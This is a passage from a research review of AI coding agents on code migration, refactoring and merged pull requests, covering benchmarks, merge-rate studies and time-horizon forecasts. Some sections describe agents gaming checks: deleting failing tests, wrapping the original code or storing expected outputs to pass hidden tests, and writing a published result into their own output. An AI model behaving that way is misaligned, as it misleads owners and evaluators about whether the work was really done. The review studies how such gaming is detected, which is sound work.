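Hiding the tests prevents an agent from editing them or storing the expected answers, but a wrapper around the original code passes hidden tests as easily as visible ones, so catching it requires inspecting the submission's code. Vals AI runs a separate checker that gives a score of zero to submissions that wrap the original, copy from it or store expected outputs.

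An agent with access to a project's tests can delete the ones that fail. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by measuring test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. The benchmark tests agents on moving 228 projects from Java 8 to Java 17 and lets them run each project's tests at any time. A migration succeeds if the project compiles, the original tests pass, and coverage falls by no more than five percentage points. If an agent deletes tests that alone cover 100 lines of a 1,000-line program, coverage falls by ten points and the migration fails.

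The researchers chose the threshold after classifying 50 attempts by hand. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 percentage points, and every drop of more than five points came from reward hacking. Many smaller drops also came from reward hacking, so the guard catches only the more obvious cases. It can also miss the removal of poorly tested code. In the example, deleting a 100-line module of which the tests ran only 20 lines would raise coverage to 76%. With this guard, the best of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, migrated 52.3% of the projects, though all seven are now well out of date.

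A numerical target can lead agents to take other shortcuts. In *XStack*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents move 20 machine-learning projects from PyTorch to JAX, two libraries for building neural networks, and from GPUs to TPUs, Google's AI chips. Each migrated project had to reproduce a result of the original, usually the published one. The researchers never told the agent the target value, and they usually didn't tell it which experiment they would grade until a first attempt had failed. Two AI judges then examined how the agent had produced each successful number, and rejected 56 of 102. In 21 of those cases, the agent had broken a rule against rebuilding its code during a second attempt, which isn't necessarily cheating. But one agent had written the published number into its results next to its own.

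Agents can also do incomplete work without cheating. In Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete*, most models kept the tests passing while they refactored code (restructured it without changing what it does), but they often left unused code behind or missed some of the places that needed the same change.

A migration must preserve the program's behavior and remove the old technology. Running the program can check only the first condition. Checking the second requires reading the code, which at this scale means relying on a language model's judgment. Two engineers independently judged 156 of Hong's attempts and agreed with the AI auditor on 140. The auditor was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

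Whether an attempt succeeds can depend on what the auditor counts as a migration. Five agents moved the text formatter cmark from C to Rust and passed every check, but all five failed the audit because the Rust reproduced the C code's structure statement by statement and kept its manual memory management. Hong's team counts these among the 30 attempts that never migrated. That seems harsh, since an owner who only wanted to get rid of C would have been satisfied. Bun's port, which kept the old architecture by design and has thousands of unsafe blocks, might have failed the same audit.

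### Why production ports succeed anyway

Bun is more than twice the size of the largest program in RepoMod-Bench, yet its port succeeded. The conditions were very different.

| | Bun port | Hong and colleagues | Li and colleagues | May and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the tests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Budget | Eleven days, about $165,000 | 6 to 30 hours; $2 to $144 per project on average | Up to 4 hours | Up to 100 steps |
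| Human guidance | Rulebook and constant supervision | Written task | Written task | Written task |
| Standard | All existing tests pass | All hidden checks pass, then six agents search for differences | Share of hidden tests passed | Compiles, original tests pass, coverage holds |

Bun's agents had a list of failing test files and worked through it until none were left. An agent without the tests has to build its own check from the old program, and it stops when that check passes. If the check misses errors, the false passes described by the retry formula end up in the final result. Neither Hong's team nor Li's repeated its benchmark with the tests visible, so it isn't known how much of the gap comes from hiding them.

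XStack gives some indirect evidence. Before submitting, Claude Opus 5 ran the original experiment to the end in JAX and compared its result with the published one. It passed on 75% of the projects, against an average of 31% for all seven agents. On one project, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that a full run would take a few hours and submitted its work without one. Claude Opus 5 is also a strong model and the most expensive of the seven to run, so its higher pass rate can't be attributed to checking alone.

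How long a check takes may matter as well. In an earlier version of XStack, the agents stayed on GPUs, and GPT-5.5 passed 116 of 117 strict checks across 12 projects. Cai and colleagues attribute the later difficulty to combining new hardware with a new framework, but the checks changed too. An agent can compare the outputs of two neural networks on the same input without training either of them, whereas reproducing a published result took up to six hours of training. If Wei is right that a check should take seconds at most, the second kind of task would be harder on any hardware.

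Bun's port also cost far more, at about 31 cents per line of the original program. Claude Opus 5, at its best setting in SWE Refactor Bench, cost about a fifth of a cent per line, although many of those lines didn't need changing. More money alone isn't enough, since Li's agents left most of their four hours unused. Sumner also made the main decisions for Bun's agents, whereas the benchmark agents had to make them all themselves.

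The standards differ enough that the same port could be accepted in production but fail a benchmark. Bun's port passed its whole test suite but still had dozens of problems. Six agents looking for differences would very likely have found at least one, and the port would not have been accepted. In SWE Refactor Bench, 140 attempts passed at least 99% of the checks but not all of them, typically failing about a dozen. An owner who could show the agent those failures might have had a usable port a day or two later. An agent can therefore do a lot of useful migration work and still score low on a benchmark, provided that someone is there to finish the work.

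### A large refactor without a test oracle

A test oracle is anything that supplies the right answer for a test, as the old program does in a migration. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a large change that had no oracle for its main purpose, so it may be a counterexample to the claim that verifiability predicts which software work AI agents automate first.

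The program was Abenhaïm's coding assistant, with 717,725 lines of TypeScript. Closing a panel used to stop the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, so that a user who reopened the panel would find the output still arriving, with nothing lost or repeated. Much of the code relied on a panel staying open throughout a request, and no test covered the new behavior because that behavior didn't exist yet.

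An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol first wrote a specification. Over the next 14 sessions it checked the specification against the existing code, making about 85 corrections until it found nothing else to change. It then wrote the code and checked it against the finished specification in 17 more sessions, making 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when the agent found no problems in two sessions in a row. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. No person reviewed the code, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs on the first run or in roughly thirty later sessions of use.

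The TypeScript compiler and the program's many existing unit tests still applied, and the agent wrote new tests as it went. But there was no independent check of whether the new behavior was right, and there is little evidence on that point. Many of the difficulties concerned timing, such as a panel closing just as new text arrives, and such bugs may appear only rarely. A bug that appears in one session out of 50 would stay hidden through 30 sessions about 55% of the time.

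Two reviews without findings aren't strong evidence either. The agent found two problems in its fifth review of the code, thirteen in its eighth, ten in its fifteenth and none in the next two. The strength of the evidence from a clean review also depends on the reviewer. In SWE Refactor Bench, six agents searched the same migrations for differences. The two that ran Claude Opus 5 found differences in more than half of the migrations, while the other four found them in about a quarter.

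Abenhaïm designed the agent, ran the project and reported the result, and his company distributes the agent. He acknowledges this, and that the project is a single case with no comparison. When a reader in an online discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* asked how he knew that the agent had chosen correctly where the request left room for choice, he answered that he didn't.

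If the account is accurate, agents can sometimes make large changes without an oracle, which rules out the strongest version of the claim. It doesn't test the comparative version, that agents succeed more often with better checks, because there was no similar job with a good check for comparison. Abenhaïm proposes that someone independent repeat the method on a public codebase. That would be more informative if agents from outside the project then searched the result for faults, as they do in SWE Refactor Bench.

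## What open-source maintainers merge and reject

Abenhaïm owned the program his agent changed, so he didn't need anyone else to accept the change. In most open-source projects, a maintainer decides whether to merge an agent's pull request and has to maintain the code afterward. These decisions are public, so researchers can test the prediction about adoption on thousands of them. If the prediction is right, maintainers should accept agents' work more readily where automatic checks are better.

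The main record is AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025) by searching for traces that agents leave, such as a bot's account name or a branch name starting with "codex/". They used a language model to sort the pull requests by kind of work. A later version holds 932,791 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), but many studies use a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The subset covers five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and ends on August 1, 2025, so its pull requests come from models that are now well over a year old.

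### Merge rates by kind of work

Agents did best at chores, meaning routine upkeep, with maintainers merging 84.0% of them, according to Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*. The merge rate was 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements.

These rates cover 7,156 of the 33,596 pull requests. Pinna's team kept a pull request only if it was closed, came from a project with a permissive license, and had a review or comment from someone other than its author. The filter removes changes that nobody visibly looked at, but it also cuts Codex's share of the data from 65% to 28%.

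*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used the whole subset and calculated a rate for each agent. The table's "all agents" column comes from Pinna and colleagues. The last three columns come from Rahman and colleagues, who count pull requests that are still open as not merged. The second column depends only on what each kind of work is meant to change, not on how often maintainers merged it.

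| Kind of work | What a project's existing tests can check | All agents, commented changes only | Codex | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chores | Whether the program still works | 84.0% | 84% | 57% | 44% |
| Documentation | Almost nothing | 82.1% | 92% | 71% | 61% |
| Refactoring | Whether behavior stayed the same, which is the goal | 71.2% | 80% | 57% | 48% |
| New features | Whether old behavior survived, but not the new behavior | 66.1% | 81% | 54% | 38% |
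| Bug fixes | Whether other behavior survived | 66.0% | 82% | 43% | 42% |
| New or changed tests | Very little about whether the tests are good | 61.5% | 84% | 50% | 37% |
| Performance | Whether behavior survived, but not speed | 55.4% | 68% | 35% | 27% |

Merge rates don't follow the strength of the automatic checks shown in the second column. Documentation has the weakest checks but one of the highest merge rates. Among the commented changes, refactoring's merge rate is only five points higher than that of feature work. The gap should be much larger if verifiability predicts merging, because existing tests should give the same results before and after refactoring, as in a migration. In the whole subset, refactoring has a higher merge rate than feature work for three agents and a lower one for Codex and Claude Code.

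The 55.4% merge rate for performance changes comes from a small sample. The published rate and standard deviation are consistent with 31 merges out of 56 pull requests, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. But the rate is also low in the whole subset, where maintainers merged about 55% of 340 performance changes. Performance has the lowest merge rate for every agent except Claude Code, which submitted only three such changes.

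Merge rate is a rough measure of whether the work was right. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from AIDev and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Small differences in the table therefore don't mean much, but the gap between documentation and performance is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

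### Why documentation does well

Part of the ranking comes from which agent did which work. Across the whole subset, maintainers merged about 79% of test changes and 69% of chores, yet no single agent had a higher rate for tests than for chores. The reversal happens because Codex, which has the highest merge rates, wrote 86% of the test changes but only 47% of the chores. This can't explain the gap between documentation and performance. Codex wrote 66% of the documentation changes and 61% of the performance changes, and four of the five agents did 24 to 36 points better on documentation. (The fifth is Claude Code, with its three performance changes.)

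Codex's high merge rates may reflect who merges its work as much as the quality of that work. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Merged, Not Measured* that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person running the agent, who usually merges them too. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to decide whether to merge.

Another possible explanation is that maintainers review documentation less closely. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests, and on 98.2% of those from Codex. But when Pinna's team looked only at changes that had received a comment or review, maintainers had still merged 82.1% of the documentation, although a single comment doesn't prove a careful review.

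In the early sample that Li, Zhang and Hassan studied, maintainers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of people's. Across all kinds of work, Codex did worse than people, at 65.3% to 76.8%. Mistakes in documentation do less harm than mistakes in code, but that probably isn't the main reason for Codex's higher rate, because people's documentation changes were merged about as often as their work in general. Agents therefore seem to be better at documentation, relative to people, than at most kinds of programming. If agents did best where work can be checked automatically, we would expect the opposite. A simpler explanation is that language models are good at writing prose.

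Documentation changes may also be smaller and more self-contained. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites earlier studies in which maintainers merged larger agent changes less often. Neither Pinna's team nor Rahman's compares changes of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to size.

These results are consistent with verifiability if human checks count as well as automatic ones. Training and retrying at scale need an automatic check, but an owner deciding whether to accept a change can use any quick one. A maintainer who knows the code can often read a paragraph about it in a minute and see whether it is right. On this view, documentation is easy to verify and belongs near the top. However, none of these studies timed maintainers checking different kinds of work, so there is no independent evidence that documentation is easier to check.

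Slightly later data suggest that the differences are narrowing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) analyzed 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025, dividing each project's use of agents into four equal periods. Documentation and build automation generally had high merge rates, while changes that implemented new functions were merged less often in the early periods. By the fourth period, merge rates for many kinds of work had converged to between 60% and 75%. Changes to type annotations, which a program can check almost completely, stayed between 76% and 82% throughout. That steadiness is what the claim would predict, but the rate was no higher than documentation's in most periods.

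### Performance can be measured, but often isn't

Speed improvements are hard to verify even though a program can time the old and new versions, so performance is not the clear counterexample to the claim that it appears to be. Qi and colleagues review research going back to 2007 on how to measure speed. One study found that the order in which a program's compiled parts are joined together can make a faster version look slower. Another found large differences between rented cloud machines. A reliable comparison needs a realistic workload, many repetitions and a controlled machine. Performance therefore does poorly on Wei's condition of low noise, which was predictable before any agent opened a pull request. Projects' existing test suites don't measure speed, only whether the program still gives the right answers.

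Qi's team studied 1,262 performance fixes that agents submitted up to October 2025. Maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. One of these was Devin's change to Cal.com, a scheduling tool. According to Devin, the change cut the time to find free slots from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Devin also added a test with a time limit. A maintainer suggested a stricter limit and merged the fix about an hour after Devin submitted it, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

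The researchers ran 30 merged fixes of this kind to see whether they worked. Eighteen produced roughly the promised improvement, three produced less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. All 30 included a change to the tests, so the maintainers had at least some automatic check to rely on.

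The same study tests the claim more fairly than the table does, because it makes comparisons within one kind of work. Maintainers did not merge fixes with tests or benchmarks more often than fixes without them, as we would expect if a check makes it easier for an owner to accept a change. The project's history with agents mattered much more. Acceptance rose from about a third for agents with little or no record in a project to 70% for those with the longest record. It also rose from 33% in projects that had previously merged the smallest share of their other agent pull requests to 84% in those that had merged the largest. Maintainers seem to rely on whether they trust the source, as they long have with human contributors. They may also be right to discount a benchmark that the agent wrote for its own fix, so this is evidence about weak checks more than about good ones.

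In newer data, maintainers still merge agents' performance fixes less often than people's. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, from the same set of projects between December 2024 and June 2026. Maintainers had merged 54.4% of the agents' and 73.3% of the people's. Among pull requests with evidence of a speed-up, agents offered benchmarks less often (46.1% against 57.2%) and more often argued from the code alone. Agents had caught up on benchmarks by the end of the period, but about half of the pull requests with evidence, from both agents and people, gave no performance figure.

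### Changes that pass the tests

These merge rates don't show how often maintainers reject work that has passed a proper test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this directly in a March 2026 study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to Python projects. An automatic grader runs hidden tests to decide whether an agent has solved each problem. Four maintainers from three of those projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent-written changes and said whether they would merge them.

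The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without being told who wrote each change. They accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another or with their own earlier decisions, so METR expressed the agents' results as a share of that 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

On this measure, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The true adjusted gap could be smaller, because a maintainer may have recognized some of the human changes. That would make the baseline too high and the agents' adjusted rates too low.

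Maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, which counts strongly against the claim about adoption. The tests were more reliable when a change failed. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change.

Maintainers gave three main kinds of reasons for rejecting changes that had passed:

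- The change didn't properly solve the problem, or contained bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The first two are ordinary false passes, which better tests could have caught. The tests weren't designed to measure code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also produced more changes that passed without solving the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that.

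Some of these complaints were more than minor. METR also asked how close each change was to something the maintainer would merge, and counted any change more than 80% of the way there as a success. Agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their automatic ones.

The study probably understates what agents can do now. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Each agent also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise. METR says the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally have asked for. METR found weak signs that the merge rate was improving more slowly than the automatic score, but these disappeared when it looked only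 at models that were the best available when they came out.

METR's earlier *Research Update*, published in August 2025, shows more precisely what a passing change can lack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, roughly what its time horizon of about an hour would suggest. METR's staff then read 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had problems with formatting or types, and one was missing part of the main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing change, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

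The percentages mean little because they are based on only four passing attempts, and the model is now very old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models appear to speed developers up, while early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. This suggests that people now spend less time on repairs, but METR warns that its newer trial is unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their work.

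### What the tests leave out

Some of the problems METR's reviewers raised are easy to check for automatically. A linter, a program that checks formatting and style rules, can find most formatting problems in seconds, and a type checker can find many type errors. An agent that ran both before submitting could have fixed these problems itself. Missing documentation is harder for a program to judge, but telling agents to write it may be enough, since they do well when documentation is the whole task. These objections don't show that the work can't be checked, and they are a reason to give agents more checks.

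Fitting a change into the rest of a project is harder. One of METR's tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji or accented letter. The human solution counts characters with a function already in the library, while the agent wrote a new helper that does much the same job. A test that compares outputs can't detect the duplication, but a maintainer has to look after both functions.

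Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests up to the end of September 2026 and found that at least 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one, a reviewer told an agent that the project more commonly used a different version of the function the agent had described. The real share is probably higher, because the method counts only comments that name the code explicitly. Farrag found no solid evidence that agents attract more of these comments than people do, so this gap in what tests cover is not specific to agents.

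Qi's performance fixes show a similar pattern. Within the same project, merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they touched than rejected ones did. Maintainers seem to prefer a fix that replaces slow code to one that adds new code around it, even though both may pass the same tests.

Another problem with feature work is that the tests cover only part of what the owner wants. Suppose the owner of the calendar program asks an agent to let users move a meeting by a number of working days. The owner supplies a few tests, such as one that checks that moving a Friday meeting by one working day puts it on Monday. The agent can pass them all while treating public holidays as working days, duplicating the existing weekday arithmetic and leaving the manual out of date. The owner may care about all three, but may not have thought about holidays until seeing the result, in which case no test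 could have covered them because nobody had decided how the program should handle them.

In a port of the same program, the old version already handles holidays in some way, well or badly, and the agent has to reproduce that behavior. If the behavior doesn't change, the manual stays accurate. When the port also keeps the old architecture, as Bun's did, the owner has already accepted the program's structure, and the agent doesn't have to guess where new code belongs. A port that passes a thorough comparison with the old program therefore meets much more of what the owner wants than a new feature that passes its tests, though the owner may still find the new code hard to maintain.

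## Whether cheap checks explain success on very long software tasks

Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to port Bun. Standard measurements from around the same time suggest that agents can complete only much shorter tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's main set of software tasks. Bun's agents ran on a newer model and had a person watching them, but neither seems enough to explain the gap between 12 hours and three engineer-years.

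Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in spring 2026 that agents can finish far longer tasks when they can easily check their own work and don't need new ideas. His argument appears in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is short for software engineering).

### A twentyfold gap

Greenblatt's category is software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need little ideation, meaning that any ideas they require are already on the internet. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and thought more than 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. He put the horizon as of March 1, 2026 at between a month and several years, assuming the agent could spend roughly what a person would cost.

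Twenty times 12 hours is 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is near the bottom of that range. But the 12-hour figure is very uncertain because METR's suite has few tasks long enough to be hard for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Multiplying both ends by 20 gives a range from under three working weeks to about eight months.

The factor of 20 is Greenblatt's informed guess, based on his own experiments and on demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. In two of the experiments, agents worked on software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and he judged that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One result came close to a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. He spent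 an hour or two writing guidance and had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up their code.

Time horizons depend on how often agents complete whole tasks, and a strict grader would count both projects as failures because neither was complete. Greenblatt also chose not to say what the projects were, so other researchers can't repeat them.

### How a cheap check lengthens the horizon

In Greenblatt's explanation, the agent first writes a test suite or a set of benchmarks, then keeps improving its program against them until the budget runs out. This works when good tests are fairly easy to write and take few resources to run, and when the agent can make progress by fixing one failure at a time. Later tests will usually expose mistakes the agent makes through confusion or bad decisions. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't affect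 every test.

In a simple model, an agent makes a serious mistake once every ten hours of work on average, and any mistake it doesn't correct ruins the project. Its chance of finishing a task of T hours is then e^(−T/10), which falls to 50% at about 7 hours. If its tests let it catch and fix 95% of its mistakes, it leaves one uncorrected every 200 hours on average, and its chance of finishing doesn't fall to 50% until about 139 hours. In this model, fixing 95% of mistakes is enough to produce Greenblatt's factor of 20.

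Catching 97.5% of the mistakes doubles the horizon again, and 98.75% doubles it once more, so each doubling takes half as much improvement as the one before. This is roughly why Greenblatt expects horizons on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially. An agent that recovered from every mistake would have no limit on task length. But an agent can't fix mistakes its tests don't catch, so if they miss one serious mistake in 20, recovery can't lengthen the horizon more than 20-fold, however good the agent is at repairs.

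Greenblatt ranks tasks by who can check them, from the ones agents do best to the ones they do worst:

1. The agent can check the result easily and cheaply while it works.
2. Developers can check the result for training or evaluation, but the agent can't easily check it.
3. The result is hard for anyone to check.

He thinks performance drops much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. This is more specific than Wei's or Karpathy's version of the claim. Developers can train a model on either of the first two groups, so a large gap between them would have to come mostly from the agent's ability to test its work and try again. Porting the weekday function belongs in the first group if the agent can run the old version. It belongs in the second if the agent must submit the port without running anything and only the grader has a parity test.

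### Half the time and nine times out of ten

Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks in this category would be years to decades. He expected the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days.

That gap is much wider than the simple model predicts. If an agent makes uncorrected mistakes at a steady rate, its 90% horizon is about 15% of its 50% horizon, so an agent that finishes half of its two-year projects should finish 90% of projects that take three to four months. A 90% horizon of only days implies that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how likely the agent is to finish them. Greenblatt says this variation is the main reason for the gap, and that chance failures on tasks the agent can usually do matter less.

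For example, suppose 15% of week-long tasks involve something the agent can't do, such as fixing an error that appears only under heavy load. Extra attempts don't help with those tasks. The 90% horizon is then under a week, even if the agent finishes half of the projects that would take a person years. An owner with one important program to migrate should care more about the 90% horizon than the 50% one, unless failure does little harm and is easy to notice.

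### MirrorCode

The benchmark closest to Greenblatt's category is MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a test in which an agent has to rewrite an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs range from file utilities and compression tools to programming language interpreters. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. In a migration, an agent can translate the existing code piece by piece, but here it has to work out its own structure.

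The agent can run the visible tests on its code without ending the attempt, but about a third of the tests stay hidden. A task is solved only if the new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, visible and hidden. Scoring runs on a separate system that doesn't have the original program, so a wrapper like those Li's agents wrote would fail. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

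In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The agent took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for dates. This counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule, but Epoch calls it near-perfect, and most owners of such a program would probably agree.

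The gotree result is very different from what Li and colleagues found with Taskwarrior, where agents typically implemented about a fifth of the commands. Seeing most of the tests probably helped with gotree, but the model was also newer and the budget larger. One attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but that no model could complete the most complex programs. The current leaderboard excludes the small programs and allows up to seven days per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with that 56%.

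MirrorCode supports Greenblatt's claim that agents can do weeks of checkable work unaided. It doesn't show that agents succeed because of the checks, since every task comes with tests and an original program they can run. To find out how much each contributes, Epoch would need to give some agents the same tasks without the tests, or without the ability to run the original.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

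MirrorCode's tasks are too short to show whether the time horizon has reached years or decades, because Epoch thinks even the most complex programs would take an engineer months. Bun's port is long enough, but one supervised success isn't enough to show that agents would succeed half the time on tasks of that length.

Other results depend heavily on what counts as success. The migrations in SWE Refactor Bench fit Greenblatt's category fairly well, since they mostly needed known methods and agents could test against the original program. Only 5.4% of attempts passed every check, so by that standard agents were well short of a 50% success rate on programs of under 90,000 lines. They were much closer if attempts that passed at least 99% of the behavior checks also count. Greenblatt warned that the horizon at high reliability would be very sensitive to the choice of tasks.

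METR's newer evaluations don't report a horizon for this category, but they show progress on checkable work. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements, adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones than those in the original suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. This fits the general claim but doesn't confirm the forecast of years to decades.

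Greenblatt also thought that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's, and says the gap is growing. But he extrapolates his METR-style figures from models' scores on a general index of AI ability, which could account for some of the difference. He also uses a higher success rate than Greenblatt, and the mix of tasks may differ. If even part of the gap is real, forecasters can't apply a horizon measured on clean, checkable tasks to ordinary company work.

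### Looking for the cause within METR's tasks

In its original time-horizon paper, from March 2025, METR scored tasks for "messiness", which covered features such as mistakes that can't be undone and the agent having no way to verify its work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but improved at a similar rate on messy and less messy ones. The models in that study are now far out of date.

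Soon after Greenblatt's post appeared, another researcher used METR's data to test several explanations at once. The researcher gave GPT-5.4 access to each task's environment and the tools an agent would have, then had it answer about 25 mostly yes-or-no questions about the task. The questions covered whether an agent could check its exact score easily and without limit, whether the task resembled a model's usual training tasks, whether known methods were enough, and whether people could divide up the work. They also covered whether the task fit Greenblatt's category, which required that it be purely software engineering, need no new ideas, and let the agent measure at least a good approximation of its score as often as it liked.

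The researcher then compared the answers with how well agents did for a task's length. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which predicts the success rate on a task that takes a person T hours:

predicted success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/T))).

Here H is the model's 50% horizon and b is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. For a model with H = 8 hours and b = 0.6, and a task that takes a person 2 hours, the ratio H/T is 4, its base-2 logarithm is 2, and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. If the model succeeds in five out of ten attempts, its success rate is 27 percentage points below the prediction. This difference, called a residual, here means that the task is harder for the model than expected from its length.

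Each task's score was its average residual across four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). If low-effort checks help, agents should beat the prediction more often on tasks that have them.

The analysis found almost no clear effects. Before looking at the full results, the researcher had picked three factors as the most promising, including Greenblatt's category without the requirement that the task be software engineering. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In a wider set of factors, the only one with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction was whether the agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of the three measures used.

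This is weak evidence about the wider claim because a program can grade every task in the suite. The analysis compares agents that can check their work easily with agents that can check it less easily, but all the tasks have a clear right answer. It includes no tasks from Greenblatt's third group, such as deciding what a product should do or whether a reorganization worked, so it can't compare such work with tasks that a program can grade.

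The null result is more informative about the gap between Greenblatt's first two groups, since the suite could contain both. Suppose half of its tasks were in his category and had a horizon 20 times longer than the rest. With b = 0.6, at the length where the curve predicts 50% success, agents would succeed on about 79% of the tasks in the category and 21% of the others. A difference that large should be visible even in noisy data, so a twentyfold gap within METR's suite seems unlikely.

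Greenblatt never claimed one, though. He compared much larger projects with METR's whole suite. Repeated testing probably helps most on projects that take weeks, because uncorrected mistakes have time to do damage, but the suite had few tasks of that length.

The measurements could also have hidden a real effect. GPT-5.4 had to answer yes or no about matters of degree, and some of the questions were vague. METR scores an attempt as zero if the model cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. Some of the human completion times are estimates, and an error in one makes the task look easier or harder for agents than it is. The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, but now thinks that simple, measurable properties may not describe the pattern well.

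### Known methods and familiar tasks

The researcher's best guess is that agents do well on tasks close to their training data and on tasks where they can improve a solution in small steps. Small steps may not be necessary if the task is routine.

One of Greenblatt's experiments suggests that even a good check is much less useful to an agent that has no known method to follow. He gave the same agent setup an AI research task that was easy to verify but involved improving something that people had already optimized well. The agents made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, compared with 3 to 12 months on the two software projects. They were bad at finding promising ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on minor adjustments. These findings are one person's judgments of a few projects.

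Agents may also have succeeded on MirrorCode because the models already knew the programs. Most of the programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch screened for memorization. Agents succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, so memorization can't be the main explanation, although it may have helped.

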